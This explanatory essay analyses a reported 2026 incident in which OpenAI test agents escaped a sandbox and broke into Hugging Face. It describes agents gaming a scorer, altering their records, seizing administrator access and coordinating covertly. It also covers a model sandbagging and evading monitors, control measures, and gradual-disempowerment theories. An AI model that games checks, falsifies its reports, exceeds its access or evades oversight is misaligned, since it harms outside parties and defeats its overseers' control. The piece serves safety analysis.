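In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and use security flaws. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox designed to isolate the agents from the internet, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

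| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training cannot reach files they need, look for ways round the block, and start leaving messages for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in ExploitGym; they advise that the test need not stop |
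| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI finds the intrusion, takes the affected system offline, makes repairs and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert shows OpenAI that agents are active in its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain the agents |
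| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

OpenAI never intended to release that research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

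The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

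Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected the scoring program to check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked and how to alter their records. The attack grew out of this attempt to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

Accounts of the agents' purpose differ. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were after the test's solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, METR found that some agents joined the attack even after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. METR had over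 a thousand transcripts, so its account is the better evidence on this point.

METR's evidence also has limits. Agents had successfully falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. The investigators had to use AI tools to read most of the material, and they say these tools were often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text.

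### Nine days from attack to discovery

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to realize that its own agents were probably responsible, and another five to stop all work on the research model. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out about its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

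The attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

How much time OpenAI had depends on what counts as the first usable sign. On 5 July it needed less than a day to go from an alert to taking the affected system offline, so one day is a fair allowance for deciding and acting. If the first sign was the alert of 19 July,

A = (11 July − 19 July) − 1 day = −9 days

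If it was the alert of 27 June,

A = (11 July − 27 June) − 1 day = 13 days

OpenAI therefore had enough time, but its staff misjudged what they saw. The on-call staff correctly traced a real alarm to the agents but let the test continue, whereas Stanislav Petrov had rightly treated a false alarm as a malfunction. Models often cheat on tests, which may have made the behaviour look routine. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know of the agents' message board or understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

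Visibility therefore requires a sensor and someone who reads it, knows which unusual behaviour matters, and has the authority to stop the work.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the latest models intended for deployment would undergo no reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

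The company also introduced stricter monitoring. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output.

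On 20 September, an agent in a training run used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, detection was far faster than in July, but stopping the run took about twice as long as the August procedure allowed.

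OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for a second time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after July were insufficient. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

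OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had first had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, according to its explanation quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no way out that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

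On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

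California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents but told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public knew about only a third of them. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. A company spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

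Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. In the same month the company described Control Room, a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room fails, it blocks the models until it is working again. Control Room greatly shortens the time needed to carry out a stop, but not the time needed to decide on one, unless the monitor triggers the stop itself, which OpenAI says it can do.

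Other developers had similar problems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times, slightly more than the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the increase may reflect greater attention after the attack on Hugging Face.

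### What a recoverable incident can show

A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI was in that situation for some days in July. It regained control because it still owned the computers and could delete the accounts that agents had created, replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers.

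For that reason, the intrusion inside OpenAI matters more to the argument than the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of the infrastructure that OpenAI used to run and contain them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that the agents had taken over "a big chunk" of the company's computing. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If the agents had kept the responders out, the intrusion would have been much harder to reverse.

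The incidents support the first two steps of the argument. Agents pursued results their developers did not intend, and gained access to other systems to get those results. The incidents only partly support the third step. The agents tried to hide things from a scorer, but they did so to pass a test, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were waiting until they were strong enough to take over.

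Critics of the argument can fairly say that clumsy attempts came first, as they predicted. Developers had two months of warning signs before the attack. But more capable models may fail in new ways. OpenAI has described a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post results on a public website, whereas earlier models had given up.

The record of known incidents is also biased toward those that are easier to detect. Suppose agents make 100 clumsy escapes and 10 careful ones, and monitors catch 90 percent of the clumsy escapes but only 10 percent of the careful ones. The developer's records would then contain 90 clumsy escapes and one careful one, so careful escapes would seem to be about 1 percent of the total instead of about 9 percent. Developers cannot tell from a long list of discovered incidents how many their monitors missed.

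### Four decisions a developer can make

A nuclear launch has one decisive order. An AI developer makes at least four separate decisions about a model, and they differ a great deal in how far people can undo them. (A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.)

| Decision | Who makes it | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|
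| Start or continue a training run | The developer's managers | They can stop the run and delete the model, but not what it has already done |
| Use the model internally, including in tests | Managers, researchers and staff on call | They can withdraw the model; damage to outsiders may remain |
| Release it on the company's own servers | Senior executives | They can restrict or end access, though customers keep what they have made with it |
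| Publish the weights | Senior executives | Nothing, once others have copies |

The July attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, before release, which people usually think of as the main decision. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. Such a law would have applied too late to prevent the attack. To prevent similar incidents, a regulator would need some authority over training and internal use, where companies now decide for themselves.

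A company cannot recall weights once it has published them. It can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it cannot enforce this, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards out. OpenAI's monitors and Control Room work only on models that run on its own systems. Theft has the same result without anyone at the company deciding to release the weights, which is one reason OpenAI now encrypts the stored copies of Astra.

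Option value favors waiting to publish a model's weights, because a company can release them later but cannot recall them once they are public. However, published weights let outside researchers study the model and keep smaller companies from depending on a few suppliers. Publishing also adds little risk if an equally capable model is already public.

In practice, the developer most willing to publish controls this decision, because the other developers' caution cannot make up for one publication. If ten developers have comparable models and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

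### Capability thresholds and promises to pause

Because governments have set few binding rules for these decisions, developers have created their own decision points. Under a *capability threshold*, a company commits to stronger safeguards once a model can do something specified in advance. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

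On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its next model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, two days later. Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of the work and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

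Astra was the first model to get this rating and had no part in the July attack, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had not triggered the highest threshold. A threshold for what one model can do alone may also miss what hundreds can do together. METR found that the agents reached some milestones they could not have reached alone.

Another problem with pledges to pause is that rivals may keep going. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a related change the year before, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει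 τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025). OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The argument for such conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the pledge then stops working when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety. Conditional pledges could still produce a joint pause if each company agreed to stop when the others did and somebody could verify that they had. Without verification, each company can reasonably expect the others to continue.

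OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop anyway after a visible and limited failure. The main part of each pause lasted about two weeks or less, and each ended when OpenAI decided its own repairs were sufficient. We can infer little from them about whether a company would stop before such a failure, when the evidence is weaker and stopping would hurt the company just as much.

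### Models that are harder to watch

Developers now rely heavily on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

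These results mostly show what the model can do when instructed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and in its tests Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

One test recreated the conditions of July, in which the models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognized some of the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its results can prove, and that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable.

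Even a model that behaves the same in tests as elsewhere could fail many times. If it made no attempt in 300 independent tests, the true rate could still be about 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 1 percent, 20,000 agents would make about 200 attempts.

OpenAI could have seen most of what happened in July if it had applied its monitoring to every test and training run. It has since closed much of that gap. But wider monitoring does not help if a model can keep the evidence out of what the monitors read. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's aims without relying on the model's written reasoning.

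### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against expecting a sudden catastrophe. It distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign both the buildings and the jobs.

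Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital or a power company will want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before giving it major ones. Society would then have years to discover faults and respond. They regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem that developers can work on during those years. They would also rather make society more resilient than restrict access to powerful models, because restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure.

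The July attack supports part of this view. The agents used passwords people had left exposed and privileges OpenAI had granted too widely, and staff set an early alert aside. Ordinary security practices, which OpenAI's report recommends, would have prevented much of the damage. Hugging Face could still repair its systems after hundreds of agents had spent days on the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack, though it had left them off for the test.

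But slow adoption limits only the access that people choose to give AI systems, and in July the agents took access without permission. The research model could break into another company without a hospital or bank adopting it first. The treacherous-turn argument also predicts that a dangerous model will perform well on minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest after release, when AI spreads through the economy, and weakest inside a developer's own laboratory, where the company can use a new model at once without outside regulatory approval.

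### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in its steady spread. The nuclear comparison is based on harms that could be global and irreversible. It also fits the July accident, in which a safeguard created a new risk of disaster, as the bomber over Thule had. OpenAI had routed its agents' downloads through an internal software store to reduce their contact with the outside world, and the store became their main way out.

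The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for control. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to produce, and inspectors can count warheads. An AI model's weights are a file that anyone can copy in secret at almost no cost. Private companies develop the leading models and sell access to them, so banning the models would also remove their everyday benefits, whereas a warhead has no use except as a weapon.

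Nuclear deterrence does not work on escaped AI agents either. If it works at all, it is because leaders fear retaliation against their own country. An agent that breaks out of a test has no country to protect, and its developer did not choose the attack. The threat of lawsuits or regulation gives the developer a reason to be careful before an escape, but cannot restrain the agent afterwards.

The AI incidents are more like the false alarms of the Cold War than like nuclear weapons themselves. In both cases, staff receive an ambiguous signal about a complicated system and have to decide whether it means disaster. A government that is prepared to wait can safely do nothing about a false nuclear alarm, but a real AI escape continues if nobody acts. Pausing an AI test that turns out to be harmless wastes only some time and money, so developers can accept many false alarms to catch one real escape.

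### Where sudden AI catastrophe stands

A sudden AI catastrophe would be as irreversible as a nuclear launch and harder to see coming, since radar can detect missiles in flight. The incidents of 2026 were much milder on every criterion.

| Criterion | Incidents of 2026 | The catastrophe Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares fear |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Identifiable people could stop each run, though staff on call did not always recognize the choice | The same decisions exist, but nobody knows which is the last safe one |
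| Visibility | Signs two months ahead that staff misjudged; nine days from attack to attribution in July, minutes to detection in September | None before the takeover if the model hides successfully |
| Time for adaptation | About 13 days after the June alert, which OpenAI did not use | Negative, unless people act without a clear sign |
| Reversibility | High for servers and credentials, lower for copied or deleted data | None; publishing a dangerous model's weights would also remove the option of shutting it down |

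## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

OpenAI could eventually date its loss of control in July 2026 and its recovery. People could also lose control of AI with no such date by handing over one task after another until they could no longer take them back. Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* seems to exclude this, because he writes that such a catastrophe must be a single event, "the decisive moment of human history", and not a series of events that is bad in total.

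In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that an AI catastrophe could be "accumulative" as well as sudden, which she calls "decisive". In her account of the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

The two views are more similar than they seem, because a slow process can also have a point of no return. Ord could call that point the decisive moment even if everybody missed it. The views still differ in practice, because people cannot plan to act at a moment they cannot recognize.

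### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Five kinds of harm have been building up, and their initials give the scenario its name, MISTER:

1. *Manipulation*: personalized propaganda and faked videos spoil public debate until people share few facts to argue from.
2. *Insecurity*: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.
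3. *Surveillance and erosion of trust*: democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
4. *Economic destabilization*: automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth.
5. *Rights infringement*: AI systems single people out unfairly, and those people have little chance to challenge the result.

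The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Because people no longer trust governments or the news, nobody can restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under the unusual conditions, countries turn inwards, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

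Elsewhere Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society weakened in this way. But the attack in the scenario blacks out parts of three continents, which would be a disaster in a healthy society too. The scenario would support her theory better if the trigger were something that people in 2025 could have survived.

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year of a blackout lasting at least a week, and a 1 percent chance of one lasting at least a month. If it can recover from any blackout shorter than a month, its chance of collapse within a decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If unemployment and distrust weaken it so much that it cannot recover from even a week-long blackout, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, although blackouts are no worse or more frequent than before. The risk accumulates in the same way as in the town that filled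 in its reservoir.

Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to later work, but lists what would help to set it, such as risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring. Without that value, an official who accepts her argument cannot tell how close society is to the threshold.

### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence that requires neither a shock nor an AI system that tries to gain power. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want. People achieve part of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think they get more of it because these systems could not run without them.

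| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages, so companies make what people want | Work, and then decisions about hiring, investment and purchases |
| States | Citizens pay taxes and serve as officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders | Sources of revenue, administration and security |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on, and an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them | The creation, selection and spread of content |

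In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left them other work, but AI might replace them in nearly all mental work. If it did, employers would have less reason to pay people, companies would have less reason to make things for them, and governments would have less reason to educate or listen to them.

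The best historical evidence for this argument comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their money from sources such as oil instead of taxes. These governments tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and pensioners in many countries have great political influence because they vote, even though they do little paid work. Strong institutions may outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them, although no country has tested this with most of its population out of work.

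Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, the state and culture to weaken one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but they lose political power because they now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

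The loss might be hard to notice because people could be getting richer. If an economy grows from 100 to 500 while the share paid to workers falls from 60 to 15 percent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 75, but they account for a much smaller part of what companies earn and governments can tax. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle even to feed themselves, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

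*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the absolute version to model gradual loss of control. In its model, widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to pay for basic needs. It classes the risk as unintentional, non-linear and involving many AI systems rather than one.

### Getting what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning amounts to trial and error on a vast scale. Machine learning will therefore do more to help police reduce reported crime than prevent crime, and more to help companies raise profits than serve their customers. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to make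 without AI systems.

Christiano doubts there would be a point at which most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Incomes would be rising, and each abuse would look like familiar lobbying or corruption. Some countries might slow down, but they would soon fall behind the others economically and militarily.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending, in which training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, these systems would behave well at first. They would start to misbehave once people depended on so many automated systems that they could not recover from all of them failing together. Christiano expects this to happen during a period of weakness, such as a war or a natural disaster. Control might also be lost quietly. For example, a general might give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

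Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on such systems. But this second ending shows that gradual and sudden loss of control can be stages of one catastrophe, because a society that has slowly given up its means of recovery is easier to take over suddenly.

### How a threat can weaken the response to it

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* offers one reason people might not stop a slow harm even when it becomes severe. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat reduces people's capacity to respond to it. For example, organized criminals who take over a city frighten witnesses and bribe the police, so each success makes the next one easier.

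AI could reduce people's ability to understand their loss of influence, to carry out a remedy, and to act together. People who rely on AI for news and advice would also rely on it to judge whether they rely on it too much. Organizations could lose the staff needed to work without it, and personalized propaganda could make it harder for citizens to agree.

Suppose a problem grows by 10 units a year. People at full strength could remove 15 units a year, but each unit of the problem reduces that capacity by a tenth of a unit.

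yearly change = 10 − (15 − 0.1 × size of the problem)

When the problem is at 40 units, people can remove 11 a year, so it shrinks. At 60 units they can remove only 9, so it grows and weakens them further. The point of no return is at 50 units, when they still have two-thirds of their original capacity. Anyone who waited until people looked helpless would act years too late. Real capacities don't come in such neat units, and according to the essay, people usually can't tell when they have passed the point of no return.

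### An agency that hands over its decisions

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate their administration because AI systems would be cheaper, faster and more consistent than officials. In a hypothetical agency, 200 caseworkers decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, or 500 each. The agency introduces an AI system that takes over another fifth of the claims each year, and managers cut the posts they no longer need. In the fifth year, they keep ten caseworkers for the most difficult claims. An experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, so if the agency needed to rebuild its staff, it could at most triple it each year.

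| End of year | Claims decided by the system | Caseworkers left | Time needed to rebuild the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 160 | 1 year |
| 2 | 40% | 120 | 1 year |
| 3 | 60% | 80 | 1 year |
| 4 | 80% | 40 | 2 years |
| 5 | 95% | 10 | 3 years |

If the agency can borrow staff from other departments for one year, it can switch the system off at any time in the first three years and still pay applicants, but it can't after the fourth cut. The managers who made that cut removed 40 posts, as their predecessors had every year before, and had no reason to think this decision was different.

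The agency's own figures would look good throughout, since each claim would cost less and take less time. Serious mistakes would come to light mainly when applicants appealed. Suppose the first rulings against the agency arrive six months before the fourth cut, ministers argue for nine months about what to do, and stopping the redundancies takes another three. Then

A = 6 − (9 + 3) = −6 months

The agency could still rebuild its staff, but some applicants would have to wait for money they live on. The longer the system ran, the more would depend on it. Colleges might stop teaching the work, and other departments might connect their own systems to the agency's. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may stop learning a skill merely because they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement more likely.

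Unlike government agencies, most companies have direct competitors. Suppose two insurers each earn 10 while people handle their claims. If one delegates the work to AI and lowers its prices, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both delegate, price cuts leave each with 8. Each insurer earns more by delegating, regardless of what the other does, so both end up with 8 instead of 10. An insurer that went back to using people would earn only 4 if the other didn't, so it will go back only if it can be sure that the other will too. Countries that compete for military or economic power could face the same problem, with no government above them to enforce an agreement.

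Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because they would have no alternative to the system they had built and the system could stop them. By then, he said, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that did not want the changes undone.

### What researchers have measured

The largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of its four authors, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

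Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
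| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Others cut off relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had affirmed. Moderate or severe potential for such harm appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

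These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day of the kind in the first row. The true rates of harm may be higher, because the study could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but one possible reason is that the kind of user who sends in ratings may have changed.

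Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters for the gradual scenarios, which assume that people will welcome many of the steps that make them lose influence. The higher ratings also give developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem, and developers who train models on users' ratings could make it worse.

The study measures whether a person's beliefs and actions remain their own in one conversation. It does not measure whether the economy or the state still needs that person, which is central to the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An accountant who used Claude sensibly every day until it replaced her would not appear in any row of the table. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two problems may be linked, because teams of people and AI could outcompete people who work alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less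 well. They have not tested this.

Loss of skill is easier to measure. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent a few months after. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. Even if AI caused all of it, hospitals could respond by having doctors work regularly without AI. A decline in one skill is far from a society that cannot manage without machines, but the study suggests that skills can fade within months.

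Companies already delegate many tasks to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in 77 percent of the business API use it sampled, customers handed tasks to the model instead of working through them with it. The figure covers one supplier's customers, many of them programmers, and does not show who makes the important decisions in these companies or whether their staff could take the work back.

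Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can delegate badly to an automated system for years and still be able to stop. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme used a simple automated calculation, with few of the checks officials had once made, to demand repayment of welfare benefits. A court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. Officials kept using the faulty system despite complaints until journalists, lawyers and courts forced them to stop.

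### Would people notice and push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. The people AI displaces next may be highly skilled professionals, who could be better at organizing.

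He also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies use AI. The loss of influence would be worldwide only if each of these systems failed to prevent it.

The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in her scenario citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and expect AI-run police and armies to make both ineffective. But both papers mostly assume that resistance fails, and neither shows why it would fail early on, while governments still need human soldiers and taxpayers.

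Competition between countries is the best reply to Jedlička, since a successful protest in one country might only move the industry to another. The Luddites' example also offers little comfort, because they lost. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a slow and quiet loss of influence is less likely, but the conflict could itself be dangerous.

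Another objection is that people can undo each step. They often can, as with any one of the agency's first three cuts, but they may have to undo many steps together, as in the fishing village. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would give people time to do this only if somebody kept the necessary staff and skills.

### What would count as losing influence?

Kulveit and colleagues define disempowered people as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Critics can reasonably ask how this differs from the present, when most individuals have almost no effect on their country's economy or laws and few understand the financial system. Christiano concedes that people could legitimately argue about whether the aims AI systems pursued were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

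A more exact test is whether a large majority that wanted to reverse an important policy, and kept wanting to for ten years, could succeed. It usually could in a working democracy, but not in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, however comfortable people were. By this test, relative disempowerment becomes an existential catastrophe only once it is permanent, and a fall in workers' share of income does not prove that the disempowerment is permanent.

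The theory is also hard to refute. Its supporters expect prosperity and quiet at first, so neither would count against it, and a crisis would seem to confirm it. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything by saying that its complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex. This is a weak reply, since a model can be realistic and still fit every possible outcome. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, an estimate that nobody has a way to check either.

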